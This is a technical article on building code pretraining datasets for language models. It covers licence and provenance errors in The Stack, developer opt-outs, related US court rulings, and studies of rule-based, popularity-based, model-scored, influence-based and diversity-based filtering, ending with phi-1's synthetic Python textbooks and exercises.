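Published code without a licence defaults to "all rights reserved", as *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) points out. Other people may read it, but they need the owner's permission to copy or adapt it unless the law provides an exception. The Stack v2's policy is therefore odd if the aim is to follow authors' wishes, because it excludes GPL code, whose authors allow reuse on certain conditions, but includes code whose authors have not allowed reuse.

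The Stack v3 has the same policy. Hugging Face labels every file as permissive or without a licence, so a developer can still select only the permissive ones. But the labels come from automatic detection, and a file labelled as having no licence may have one that ScanCode missed. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article on the release, warns that the labels are prone to error and that the unlicensed files carry no public right of reuse.

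### Tracing copied files to their source

A correct licence label depends on knowing where a file came from. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked the origins of files in The Stack v2 using World of Code, a research archive that covers the version histories of nearly all public projects. They looked up each file by its Git hash. For every file that occurred in more than one project, they found the earliest-dated commit that contained it and treated that commit's project as the origin. They then compared this project and its licence with those recorded in the dataset.

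The study covered the full dataset of 583 million files and a smaller training set of 87 million, which had been deduplicated and filtered for quality. In the smaller set, 11.30% of files had been reused in this sense, and 61.78% of those had the wrong recorded origin. In the full set, 15.49% had been reused, and 67.41% of those had the wrong recorded origin. These error rates apply only to reused files. Across the whole smaller set, about 7% of files had the wrong origin.

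A wrong origin does not always mean a wrong licence. For the files with a wrong origin, the licences compare as follows, in thousands of files:

| Licence in The Stack v2 | Licence of the earliest project | Smaller set | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3,269 | 26,605 |
| Permissive | Permissive | 1,149 | 11,806 |
| Permissive | None | 722 | 10,258 |
| None | Permissive | 658 | 9,310 |
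| None | Restrictive | 193 | 1,869 |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 93 | 1,024 |

About 286,000 files in the smaller set (0.3%) and 2.9 million in the full set (0.5%) came from projects with restrictive licences. These shares are small, but they amount to many possible violations. A more common error was to label a file permissive when its earliest project had no licence. Of the files in the table that The Stack v2 labelled permissive, 41% of those in the smaller set came from a project with a restrictive licence or none.

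Even when the two licences match, a wrongly recorded origin can lead users to credit the wrong person. MIT and similar licences require anyone who passes on the code to keep the author's notice. On the dataset's official page, *the-stack-v2*, BigCode tells users to follow the original licences and supplies the recorded repository to help them do so. For most reused files, that repository belongs to someone who copied the code.

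The audit's counts are uncertain. Jahanshahi and Mockus assumed that a project's licence applied to all its files, although individual files can have different terms. A file may also have existed outside public repositories before its first recorded commit. And an owner can release the same code under two licences, which makes a later permissive copy legitimate. The counted files therefore need checking, since some will turn out to be lawful copies.

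### How opt-outs work

Owners can also ask for their code to be removed, whatever its licence. Originally, a developer gave a GitHub username and confirmed it by opening a request in a private repository. Kocetkov and colleagues then removed all public repositories under that name from the next release and kept a record so that the code would not return in later ones. They later let developers choose particular repositories and accepted requests about commits and GitHub issues.

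Few people used the opt-out process before the StarCoder2 family of models was trained on The Stack v2. Lozhkov and colleagues announced the training run on X and accepted requests until 20 November 2023. They removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, a total of 22,066 files from a dataset of hundreds of millions. Many other programmers had probably never heard of the dataset, so the low number does not show that they agreed to the use of their code.

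BigCode published version 2.1.0 of The Stack after removing repositories whose owners had opted out before 9 April 2024. The latest edition, The Stack v3, was released in 2026 as version 3.0 and uses a crawl that ended in August 2025. Developers can search for their code with "Am I in The Stack?" and request its removal. Hugging Face applied existing requests before releasing v3 and says it will remove further repositories before each patch release.

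An opt-out removes code from the next version of a dataset but does not affect models already trained on earlier versions. In *Legal issue(s)*, a developer posting as arborelia complained that Hugging Face still distributed version 2.0.1 of The Stack v2, on which StarCoder2 had been trained, although version 2.1 no longer included their code. The dataset's terms require users to update their copies but not to retrain their models. Arborelia also objected to relying on opt-outs at all, arguing that copyright requires permission in advance.

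The opt-out process also works by repository, so if somebody else has pasted a developer's file into their own project, removing the developer's repository may leave that copy in the dataset. Contributors to shared projects can also have trouble opting out. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a thread on the forum of the Linux project NixOS, one contributor wanted their work removed but had no authority to submit a request for the organisation. Another participant asked why anyone who objected would contribute to an MIT-licensed project, since that licence lets anyone reuse the code.

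### The legal position in the United States

US courts have not settled whether developers may train models on public code without permission. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without the author's name or licence. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits removing such information from copies of a work. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, reasoned that Copilot removes nothing, because it creates new works that never contained the information. The court refused to consider whether the companies had stripped the information while preparing training data, because the plaintiffs had forfeited that argument. Khurana & Khurana's *Generated, Not Copied* (2026) explains that the ruling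 does not decide whether training on copyrighted material is lawful. According to National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules*, the ruling also leaves open whether the output infringes copyright, and the programmers' breach-of-contract claims are still before the district court. In a separate case about books, a California judge held that Meta's training was fair use, an exception to copyright. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors have asked to appeal that decision, pointing to conflicting rulings.

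## Filtering by simple rules and by popularity

A licence filter doesn't examine the code itself. The simplest filters that examine the code measure surface features, such as line length or the share of characters that are letters. They need no trained model, so they take little compute and developers can run them on billions of files. Another simple filter uses a repository's popularity as a sign of quality.

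### Line length, characters and generated files

Chen and colleagues removed a file from Codex's training data if its lines averaged more than 100 characters, if any line had more than 1,000, if few of its characters were letters or digits, or if it was probably machine-generated. Most later pipelines use some version of these rules, including BigCode's for The Stack v2 and for StarCoder, its 2023 code model.

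The limit on average length removes tables of data saved as code, as well as minified code, which a tool has squeezed onto a few very long lines so that web pages load faster. The limit on the longest line removes otherwise ordinary files with one huge line, often an image or a font stored as text. If a file has 99 lines of 40 characters and one of 1,001, the average is about 50, so only the second rule removes it. The other 99 lines may be good code, for example a program with a security certificate pasted into it. The Stack v2 relaxes both limits for formats such as HTML, Markdown and TeX, in which a whole paragraph often sits on one line.

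Chen and colleagues didn't specify what share of a file's characters must be letters or digits. The Stack v2 removes files in which fewer than 25% of the characters are letters. Because digits don't count, this filter also catches long lists of numbers, but it can remove working programs too. When BigCode tried it for StarCoder, it wrongly flagged many assembly files, so the team checked by hand which file types it suited. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a family of code models, shows a Python script that a filter based on character counts could easily misclassify as a data file, because it stores the picture for an LED display as rows of numbers.

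The Stack v2's pipeline looks for generated code by running a detection library and searching the first five lines of each file for phrases such as "auto-generated". Generated code is often correct but repetitive, and *Seed-Coder* warns that it may introduce rigidity in pretraining. The phrase search misses generated files that lack such a notice, and it can remove a hand-written program whose opening comment describes its output as "auto-generated".

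### Stricter sets of rules

Huang and colleagues wrote about 130 rules for OpenCoder, compared with about 15 for each of the first two editions of The Stack. Some apply to any text, some to all code and some to one of eight languages. These are examples for Python:

| OpenCoder removes a file if | Reason | Good code at risk |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of lines are placeholders such as "TODO" or "FIXME" | The model may write placeholders instead of code | Sound files with a note about future work |
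| More than 40% of lines contain an `assert` statement | Such files are often simple, repetitive tests | Thorough tests |
| More than 30% of lines are imports | The file contains little logic | Index files that tie a package together |
| Function definitions exceed 20% of lines | The functions may be too simple | Collections of small helper functions |

The first limit is very strict, since a single TODO comment exceeds it in any file of fewer than 100 lines.

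The table below compares how much of each language, by volume, the filters removed after deduplication. The StarCoder figures include the removal of benchmark problems, and the two pipelines started from different collections of files.

| Language | Removed for StarCoder | Removed for OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 80% | 82% |
| JavaScript | 54% | 88% |
| Python | 6% | 45% |
| C++ | 4% | 53% |
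| Java | 3% | 33% |

Both pipelines discarded most of the HTML, which is largely markup. They differed far more on Python, C++ and Java, where OpenCoder's rules removed between a third and a half of the code.

To set the thresholds, Huang and colleagues looked at the files that each rule alone would remove and judged whether those files should be removed. They did not train a separate model to test each rule, but they compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on their finished dataset and on The Stack v2's training set. The model trained on their data learned more efficiently. However, the datasets also differed in deduplication and in the amount of web text, so the rules may account for only part of the gain.

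*SynthCoder* (2025), a report on training models for code completion, adopted OpenCoder's rules unchanged. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how strictly to apply them. They modified the rules slightly, counted how many each file broke, and trained models with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, on datasets with different limits on violations. Accepting up to six violations gave the best overall results. Accepting none removed too much useful code, and using no filter left too much noise. Breaking one rule therefore seems to be weak evidence against a file, although the team published only the ranking and not the scores.

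Rules can also conflict. *Seed-Coder* gives the example of a class template with long comments, which some programmers would keep for its explanations and others would remove for having so little code. A short file of library calls may look trivial, but it shows how to use the library. *Seed-Coder* argues that such disagreements make hand-written rules laborious to maintain across many languages, and proposes scoring files with a model instead.

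### Parsers, linters and compilers

A parser checks whether a file follows the syntax of its language. Kocetkov and colleagues ran Python's compiler, which checks little more than syntax, on 10,000 Python files from The Stack, and only 0.7% failed. Syntax checks therefore remove very little Python code, and most of the bugs in the corpus must be of other kinds.

In other languages, a parser can reject good code. Pennino and colleagues found syntax errors in 0.7% of the Java files and 1.4% of the Python files they took from Stack-Edu, but in 9.6% of the C++ files and 12.1% of the C files. Most of the C and C++ errors came from macros, abbreviations that a separate program expands before compilation. A parser that reads the unexpanded macro may report an error in code that compiles normally. *Seed-Coder* describes discarding every file with a syntax error, which may remove many sound C and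 C++ files from the training data.

Requiring a file to compile is much harsher. *CompCodeVet* (2023) reports that only 0.31% of the samples from The Stack compiled in a test of 50,000 C and 50,000 C++ samples, even though the test ignored errors from the final linking step. A C file usually depends on definitions in other files of its project, so it can fail on its own even if the whole project compiles. To avoid this, a compile check would need the whole repository and its libraries, so it would take far more work than parsing.

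Linters are programs that check code for poor style and common mistakes. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a study of how training on code affects reasoning, describes a pipeline that checks Python against the PEP 8 style guide and JavaScript against basic rules from the linter ESLint. The pipeline also limits lines to 150 or 200 characters, depending on the language, and discards files with less than 30% executable code.

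A program's style and syntax don't show whether it does what it should. *Seed-Coder* gives the example of a Python function that is supposed to describe a temperature in words. The function has short lines, plenty of letters, a helpful comment and valid syntax. It should print "Freezing" below zero, but the code requires the temperature to be both below 0 and above 1, so that message never appears.

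### Comments and characters per token

The evidence for most of these rules is that the files they remove look bad. Ben Allal and colleagues tested three further filters by training a model on the output of each, with the same model size, languages and training budget as in their test of stricter deduplication. The baseline data had already passed near-deduplication and the line-length and character rules, so the experiment shows only what each new filter adds.

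The team filtered files by their comments, on the assumption that good code has documentation. They removed files whose ratio of comment to code characters was below 1%, and those above 80%, which they had found to be of poor quality. About 20% of the Python and Java files and 45% of the JavaScript files had no comments. The filter reduced the volume of data by 20%.

A second filter used the average number of characters per token. A tokeniser gives common strings their own tokens, so ordinary code has more characters per token than random strings. The team removed files with a ratio below 2.5 in Python, 2.9 in Java and 2.6 in JavaScript, which made up about 5% of the data. They warned that the filter may also remove files with comments in languages other than English.

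The third filter kept only files from repositories with at least five GitHub stars, which removed 69% of the data. Raising the minimum to ten stars would have removed only another 5%, because most of the excluded files came from repositories with few or no stars.

The results are percentages. The last column gives the scores for restoring a missing line exactly, a task known as infilling:

| Language | Filter | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 | Infilling |
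|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Baseline | 12 | 36 | 27 | 67 | 42 |
| Python | Comments | 14 | 38 | 30 | 69 | 44 |
| Python | Characters per token | 14 | 36 | 28 | 68 | 45 |
| Python | Five or more stars | 10 | 31 | 24 | 63 | 37 |
| Java | Baseline | 10 | 35 | 23 | 54 | 64 |
| Java | Comments | 11 | 35 | 22 | 52 | 62 |
| Java | Characters per token | 11 | 35 | 22 | 53 | 67 |
| Java | Five or more stars | 8 | 30 | 18 | 49 | 54 |
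| JavaScript | Baseline | 12 | 33 | 25 | 64 | 61 |
| JavaScript | Comments | 12 | 35 | 25 | 65 | 59 |
| JavaScript | Characters per token | 10 | 35 | 24 | 65 | 65 |
| JavaScript | Five or more stars | 8 | 30 | 19 | 59 | 57 |

The comment filter raised pass@100 on HumanEval by 0 to 2 points but lowered the MBPP score in Java by 2. Two points on HumanEval are about three problems, so these differences may be noise. Ben Allal and colleagues still used the filter for the final SantaCoder model, together with stricter deduplication.

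Filtering by characters per token made little difference when the models wrote whole functions, but it improved infilling in all three languages, by 3 to 4 points in the table.

### Why selecting popular repositories hurt

The stars filter lowered every score in the table. Ben Allal and colleagues reported losses of 3 to 6 points on pass@100 and 5 to 11 points on infilling, calculated before rounding. This surprised them, because earlier projects had used stars to select good code. *Public Git Archive* (2018), for example, presents a dataset of 182,014 repositories with at least 50 stars each and describes star counts as a proxy for public awareness and project quality.

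The simplest explanation is that the filter left too little data and the model trained on the same files repeatedly, though Kocetkov and colleagues' deduplication results suggest that repetition alone doesn't usually do so much damage. Assuming three characters per token, training went through the starred repositories about four times and the baseline's larger set a little more than once.

Ben Allal and colleagues also tracked pass@100 on the Python version of HumanEval during training. The model trained on starred repositories fell behind early, so they concluded that the amount of data could not be the only cause. By the same estimate, that model finished its first pass through the data after about a quarter of the run. Until then, both models were training on new files, so any gap that opened in this period would have to come from which files the filter had kept, not from repetition.

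Huang and colleagues repeated the test for OpenCoder with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on all their data and one on files from repositories with at least five stars. The second model again did worse on HumanEval and MBPP, although its training loss was lower. They suggest that the starred files were of better quality but less varied. A plot of the files' embeddings showed that the filter had changed the distribution of the data and reduced its diversity.

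The lower loss fits this explanation, because a less varied corpus is easier to predict. It is weaker evidence that the starred code was better, because each model's loss was measured on its own data, and training loss also falls when a model is trained on the same files repeatedly.

Neither team trained a model on a random sample as small as the starred set, so the effect of having less data can't be separated from the effect of selection. Model size may also matter. The developers of Step 3.5 Flash report that experiments with small models make repeating data look better than it is, because small models cannot memorise many rare patterns. If that applies here, a larger model might lose even more from the stars filter.

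Stars may also measure something other than the clarity of individual files. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, surveyed 791 developers and found that three in four considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. They also warn researchers about the risks of selecting projects by stars and stress the importance of promotion on social media. A star applies to a whole project, including its configuration files and least readable code. Someone may star a database engine because it is fast, although few of its files would help a beginner.

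Student exercises and small personal projects rarely attract stars, but they contain many short, standalone functions like those in HumanEval and MBPP. More than 40% of the files in the SantaCoder data came from repositories with no stars. Huang and colleagues also found plenty of well-structured code with substantial algorithms when they examined their filter's effect. Requiring stars probably removed much of the code that most resembled the benchmark problems.

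The benchmarks in both experiments consist of short functions, and even the infilling test used solutions to HumanEval problems, so the stars filter could be less harmful, or even useful, for other kinds of work. The starred data did better in one test, in which Ben Allal and colleagues had their models describe Python functions and measured the overlap with human-written descriptions using BLEU, a standard score. The model trained on starred repositories scored 18.04, compared with 17.67 for the baseline.

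The paper attributes this gain to the larger share of Python in the starred data, 32% compared with 28% in the baseline. The comment filter's results are consistent with this explanation, since it ranked second among the filters in both Python share and score. But the extra Python makes it more surprising that the stars model scored lower on the Python coding problems.

*Dolma* (2024), a paper on a public dataset of three trillion tokens, reports a result that seems, by contrast, to support filtering by stars. Adding a set of rules based on StarCoder's to an earlier set improved both the model's predictions of code and its benchmark scores. According to the paper, the added rules excluded repositories with few or no stars, but they also excluded files with too few or too many comments and HTML pages with little text. The gain may have come from these other rules, despite the stars filter.

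### How newer pipelines use stars

Recent pipelines mostly use stars for narrower purposes. For example, OpenCoder and The Stack v3 use them only to decide which copy of duplicated code to keep, which removes little or no distinct code.

Some developers still set a minimum number of stars when they collect project histories. For its commit data, *Seed-Coder* selected 140,000 repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. Their 74 million commits became about 100 billion tokens of training data. The paper describes no such requirement for ordinary code files. Step 3.5 Flash used commits, issues and pull requests (proposed changes that other programmers can review) from repositories with more than 10 stars.

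Popularity may be a better guide here. Projects with many users are more likely to have several contributors who explain their changes and review each other's, whereas the history of a personal project may consist of commits labelled "update". The SantaCoder and OpenCoder experiments tested only the selection of code files, so they do not show whether a minimum number of stars helps with this kind of data.

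## Scoring files with classifiers and language models

Rules that count characters and comments don't measure what a program does. A language model can read a whole file and rate it against a written standard, but running a large model on every file in a corpus would cost too much. Developers usually have a strong model rate a sample of files, then train a much cheaper classifier to predict those ratings. They run the classifier on the whole corpus and use its scores to weight each file in training. In the reweighting formula, files below a threshold get a weight of zero, and high-scoring files can get a weight above one.

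This procedure can go wrong in two ways. The rating standard may reward the wrong qualities, or the classifier may predict the ratings badly.

### The filter for phi-1

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this procedure in *Textbooks Are All You Need* to prepare data for phi-1, a small Python model from Microsoft Research. They started with the deduplicated Python files from The Stack and material from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which together contained over 35 million samples and 35 billion tokens. In a random selection, they found many samples that depended on other files, consisted of settings and other boilerplate, or had their algorithms buried in poorly documented functions. They suspected that a model, like a student, would learn more from material resembling a good textbook.

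GPT-4 rated about 100,000 samples, or 0.3% of the total, by their educational value for someone learning basic coding concepts. The team then used CodeGen, an existing code model, to turn each sample into an embedding. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict GPT-4's ratings from these embeddings. The filtered dataset had about 6 billion tokens.

To test the filter, they trained models with 350 million parameters. With unfiltered data, the HumanEval score levelled off at 12.19%, even after 96,000 steps (about 200 billion tokens). With filtered data, it reached 17.68% after 36,000 steps (about 76 billion tokens). Adding synthetic textbooks raised it to 20.12%.

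This smaller dataset gave better results than the full one, unlike the permissive and starred datasets. The model trained on it went through its data about 13 times, and the other model about six times, so the gain must come from which files the filter kept.

The gain is still modest in absolute terms, at 29 solved problems instead of 20, and some of it may come from a closer match between the training data and the test. The paper's example of low educational value is part of an editor plugin that sets the initial values of nearly twenty fields. Its example of high value is three short functions for working with vectors, each with a one-line description. HumanEval problems are also short functions with descriptions, so the filter probably made the training data more like them.

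A high rating doesn't guarantee that the code matches its description, either. One of the three vector functions is described as computing the cosine distance but returns twice the usual value.

### Seed-Coder's rating standard

The standard in *Seed-Coder* is closer to a code review than to a lesson for beginners. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Readability | Comments, descriptions of functions, consistent formatting, good names |
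| Modularity | Short functions and classes, each with one clear task |
| Clarity | Little repeated code, few commented-out blocks or debugging messages |
| Reusability | No syntax or logical errors, little hard-coded data, complete functionality |

A separate rule gives zero to files that are mostly configuration or data, contain almost no logic, or were generated automatically. All other files score from 1 to 10. The prompt requires the rater to explain its assessment before giving the score, but the developers kept only the score.

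DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a general language model, rated 222,066 files in 21 languages. The developers compared its scores with those of GPT-4 Turbo and another DeepSeek model and found them consistent, apart from minor disagreements about which files deserved a zero. This agreement shows that the models apply the standard similarly, though they could all share the same bias.

The developers then trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters to predict the score as a number, which let them choose the threshold later. To preserve variety, they removed only the lowest-scoring files, about 10%, and kept about a trillion tokens in 89 languages. Deduplication and syntax checks had already reduced the raw data by about 98%.

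On 1,178 test files, the predicted scores differed from DeepSeek's by an average of 0.91 points. The scorer was less accurate on the less common scores, so the average error rose to 1.37 when every score from 0 to 10 counted equally. It did especially badly on files that should have received a zero. These are the files the cut most needs to remove, so some configuration and generated code probably remained.

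*Seed-Coder* supports the filter with a plot comparing benchmark scores during pretraining on the filtered data and on data that had passed only minimal rules.

### Stack-Edu

Stack-Edu is a dataset of educational code in 15 programming languages. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model, describes how the model's developers built Stack-Edu from StarCoder2Data, the training set of StarCoder2. They used Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate samples from 0 to 5 for educational quality, then trained a separate classifier for each language, because signs of quality differ between, say, Python and C.

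*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) adds that the starting data had about 450 billion tokens and that Llama rated 500,000 fragments. With a threshold of 3, most of the classifiers had an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines precision, the share of selected files that meet the threshold, with recall, the share of files meeting the threshold that the classifier selects. If both are 0.7, three in ten selected files fall below the threshold by Llama's ratings, and the classifier misses three in ten of the files that meet it.

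The same paper criticises Stack-Edu for discarding weak files without repairing the ones it keeps, which may still have inconsistent names or lack context. Pennino and colleagues searched for repeated structures and found that the classifiers also leave in plenty of boilerplate.

### Thresholds, tiers and sampling weights

A filter with a single threshold treats a file that barely passes the same as an excellent one. Some developers instead sort files into quality tiers, as the InternLM2 team did when it trained on the best files more than once.

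*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company JD.com, defines scores between 2.5 and 6 as medium quality and those above 6 as high. A code model with 32 billion parameters rated each sample ten times, and the developers used the lowest rating to train a scorer with 3 billion parameters. This penalises samples whose ratings vary. For example, a sample rated 8 nine times and 3 once gets a 3, despite averaging 7.5, while one rated 6 all ten times gets a 6.

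The developers also found some of their rules too aggressive and moved them from the filtering stage to the scoring stage. A file that breaks such a rule can stay in the dataset if it is otherwise good. *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), a report from the IT company Infosys, similarly sorts code into three tiers using a combination of rule-based measurements, the Stack-Edu classifier and a model that judges readability. According to the report, no single method measures quality definitively.

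Scores can also determine how often each file appears in training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, tested this on Stack-Edu with short annealing runs, which continue training briefly while lowering the learning rate. Sampling based on the scores gave better results on code benchmarks than either using Stack-Edu in its natural proportions or taking only the top-scoring files in each language.

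### A smaller gain over rule-based filtering

Scoring files with a model takes much more computation than applying rules, so developers need to know how much it adds. In *daVinci-LLM*, a study of pretraining with a 3-billion-parameter model, the developers compared the two methods. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to score code by Seed-Coder's standard. They then trained for 500 billion tokens with each kind of filtering. The results are percentages:

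| Benchmark | Rule-based filtering | Model scoring | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.43 | 54.70 | +0.27 |
| EvalPlus (stricter tests) | 48.58 | 48.39 | −0.19 |
| MBPP | 42.40 | 45.80 | +3.40 |
| Average for code | 48.47 | 49.63 | +1.16 |
| Average for all 19 benchmarks | 46.66 | 46.93 | +0.27 |

Nearly all of the gain came from MBPP. The change on HumanEval amounts to less than half a problem. The paper suggests that clear examples help more with basic programming than with advanced algorithms. But HumanEval problems are short functions too, and the comparison has only one result for each method, so chance may account for part of the difference.

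The gain is much smaller than phi-1's, and several differences between the experiments could explain this, including the baseline. Gunasekar and colleagues compared their filter with data that had only been deduplicated, whereas the daVinci-LLM baseline had also passed rule-based filters. According to the paper, model scoring removed configuration files, tables of constants, generated code and files with little logic. Rules already catch many such files, so there was less left for the model to improve.

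The filters also had different aims. Phi-1's filter kept about a sixth of the tokens and selected for lessons in basic programming, which suits HumanEval, while Seed-Coder's standard covers software more broadly. A filter as strict as phi-1's would also be hard to use in a long training run, since training on 500 billion tokens from its output would require more than 80 passes through the same data.

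Training history may have mattered as well. The final daVinci-LLM model averaged 39.58% after its first 6 trillion tokens, well below either model in the comparison. Those two models therefore probably started from an already trained model and differed only in their last 500 billion tokens. In the final training recipe, code never made up more than 30% of the data. If the comparison used a similar mixture, most of the tokens were the same for both methods.

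The daVinci-LLM model has almost nine times as many parameters as the one used to test phi-1's filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggests that larger models benefit more from mediocre web text, and the same may be true of code.

None of these experiments separates the effects of the baseline, filter strictness, training length and model size. The difference in baselines has the most direct support as an explanation for the different gains, because model scoring removed the kinds of files that rules target. A developer who already has good rules should probably expect a gain closer to daVinci-LLM's than to phi-1's.

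### What the scores reward

A model can detect problems that rules miss. Seed-Coder's criteria include the absence of logical errors, so a model that applies them well could lower the score of the temperature function that never prints "Freezing". But the model only reads the code and doesn't run any tests, and the criteria don't mention security or speed.

The criteria focus much more on presentation. The prompt lists comments and function descriptions first. For continued pretraining, the developers later trained another classifier to find especially good data, and the examples it learned to reject included high-scoring code without comments. The evidence that comments help is weak, since SantaCoder's comment filter made little difference.

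Some valuable code fits the standard poorly. A device driver may need long tables of hardware addresses, and a fast numerical routine may repeat similar lines to avoid loop overhead. A rater could treat the tables as hard-coded data and the similar lines as repetition. The zero-score rule could even exclude the LED display script that *Seed-Coder* gives as an example. A beginner's standard such as phi-1's would probably rate systems code even lower.

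Seed-Coder reports a similar bias in the scoring of web pages about code. Documentation and online shops received consistently high scores because of their tidy, standardised layout, while forums scored lower despite containing valuable discussions. The developers therefore set separate thresholds and sampling rates for each type of site. The same method could keep drivers or numerical code from having to compete with tutorials, provided a classifier can recognise those kinds of code.

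### Estimating a file's influence on a task

Another approach is to measure how a file changes the model. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large*, define the influence of a file x on a task as

I(x; D) = L(D | M) − L(D | A(M, x))

where M is the current model, A(M, x) is the same model after one training step on x, and L is the loss on D, a set of problems with reference solutions. If the step lowers the loss from 0.800 to 0.799, the file has an influence of 0.001. A negative value means that the step made the model worse at predicting the solutions.

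The team used loss because running generated programs after every step would take too long. They first trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code and saved 20 versions during training. On each of seven tasks, the loss on reference solutions tracked the actual scores, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.96.

They then calculated the influence of 20,000 new files in ten languages and continued training on either the top half or the bottom half. The top half gave better results on most tasks, so the ranking contains useful information. But no group was trained on randomly chosen files, so the experiment doesn't show how much selection improves on unselected data. The reference problems also came from the same benchmarks as the final tests, so selecting files by their influence on those problems steers training towards the test, even if the solutions never enter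 the training data.

Which files were most useful changed as the model learned. The correlation between influence scores at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens was 0.56, and between 20 billion and 100 billion it was only 0.26. Scores became more stable later, with a correlation of 0.69 between 80 billion and 100 billion tokens. Clearly harmful files were more consistent over time than clearly helpful ones, which is an argument for cutting the worst files, as Seed-Coder does, rather than picking out the best.

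Influence also depended on the task. Files that helped with HumanEval in Python tended to help with its Java and C++ versions, but to be slightly harmful for DS-1000, a set of data science problems also in Python. Python files were no more helpful on average for Python tasks than files in other languages, but their influence varied more, so selecting among them matters more.

Xing and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the educational value of the files from 1 to 5, much as GPT-4 had done for phi-1. About 90% received a 1 or 2. Average influence across all tasks fell slightly as the rating rose from 1 to 4, though influence on HumanEval in Java increased. The differences were small, and the ratings did not separate helpful files from harmful ones. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a file is for the model to predict, did not separate them any better.

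This result weakens the assumption that a file's educational rating measures its value for training, but it doesn't show that educational filters are useless. It measures the effect of a single step on a single file, late in the training of one small model, whereas phi-1's filter changed the data for a whole run. Many clear explanations together may help in ways that no single one does.

Calculating influence for a whole corpus currently takes too much computation, because every file requires a training step and then a test on the reference problems. Xing and colleagues tried the usual shortcut of training a small language model, RoBERTa, on 20,000 examples to predict the scores. The correlation between predicted and true scores never exceeded 0.17, even with 80,000 examples, and a model trained on the data selected this way did not significantly outperform one trained on a random selection.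 They suggest reserving the full calculation for smaller datasets, such as those used in fine-tuning.

### Selecting for diversity

Any filter that prefers one kind of file reduces variety, which may have been part of the trouble with GitHub stars. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score*, select documents for variety and ignore quality. They represent each document as an embedding and give a candidate z the leverage score

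ℓ(z; X) = zᵀ (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ z

where the rows of X are the embeddings of the n documents already selected, I is the identity matrix and λ is a very small constant. The score is high if z points in a direction that few selected documents share. Suppose that 90% of the selected documents point in one direction and 10% in another at right angles to it. A new document scores about 1/0.9, or 1.1, in the common direction and 1/0.1, or 10, in the rare one. The algorithm repeatedly adds the highest-scoring candidates and updates X.

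Ma and colleagues compared this method with DCLM-fastText, a widely used quality filter for web text. The filter's developers trained it to recognise text that resembles answers to instructions and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. The team trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, using either web text alone or 70% web text and 30% code. They measured code ability in bits per byte, which shows how well a model predicts reference solutions (lower is better), and language ability as average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

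| Selection of web text | Code, web only | Code, with 30% code data | Language, web only | Language, with 30% code data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.73 | 0.645 | 47.7% | 49.3% |
| Quality filter, top 40% | 2.67 | 0.637 | 50.2% | 51.5% |
| Leverage scores, top 40% | 2.56 | 0.625 | 48.9% | 49.9% |

The quality filter gave the best language scores, but the models trained on its output were worse at code than those trained on data selected for diversity. Ma and colleagues think the filter removed too many web pages about code. Adding code data shrank the gap to about 2%. The quality-filtered models still predicted code better than those trained on random web text. The filter was a general one for web text, and a scorer designed for code, like Seed-Coder's, might keep more of the relevant pages. Bits per byte also doesn't show whether the programs a model writes will pass tests.

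The team also used leverage scores to choose among code files in six languages. With quality-filtered web text, selecting half of the code this way lowered the average to 0.637 bits per byte, from 0.663 with a random choice. Selecting 40% lowered it only to 0.650, and predictions became worse for Go and for the HumanEval solutions.

Selecting for diversity may give a high score to a file of random characters because it resembles nothing else. The code in these experiments came from StarCoder's training data, which had already been through rule-based filters. Without such filters, the method might select a lot of junk.

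## Synthetic textbooks and exercises: the phi-1 experiment

A filter can only choose among files that people have already published. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore trained phi-1 on both filtered code and new Python textbooks and exercises, which they generated with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model.

The phi-1 filter was meant to remove unclear and incomplete files, but "Textbooks Are All You Need" also complains that public code is unbalanced, covering some topics and skills far more than others. A filter can't add material on topics that few people have written about. All these complaints are about how useful the code is for learning, not about bugs or security.

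### What GPT-3.5 wrote

The textbooks contain less than 1 billion tokens of prose and short pieces of Python, on topics the team chose to encourage reasoning and basic algorithmic skills. One passage explains that a matrix is singular if its determinant is zero, then defines a function that calculates the determinant and checks whether it equals zero. The function illustrates the definition well but is unreliable in practice, because rounding can make the calculated determinant of a singular matrix slightly different from zero.

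The roughly 880,000 exercises total less than 180 million tokens, or about 200 tokens each. Each exercise gives a function's name, arguments and description, followed by a solution. HumanEval problems have the same format.

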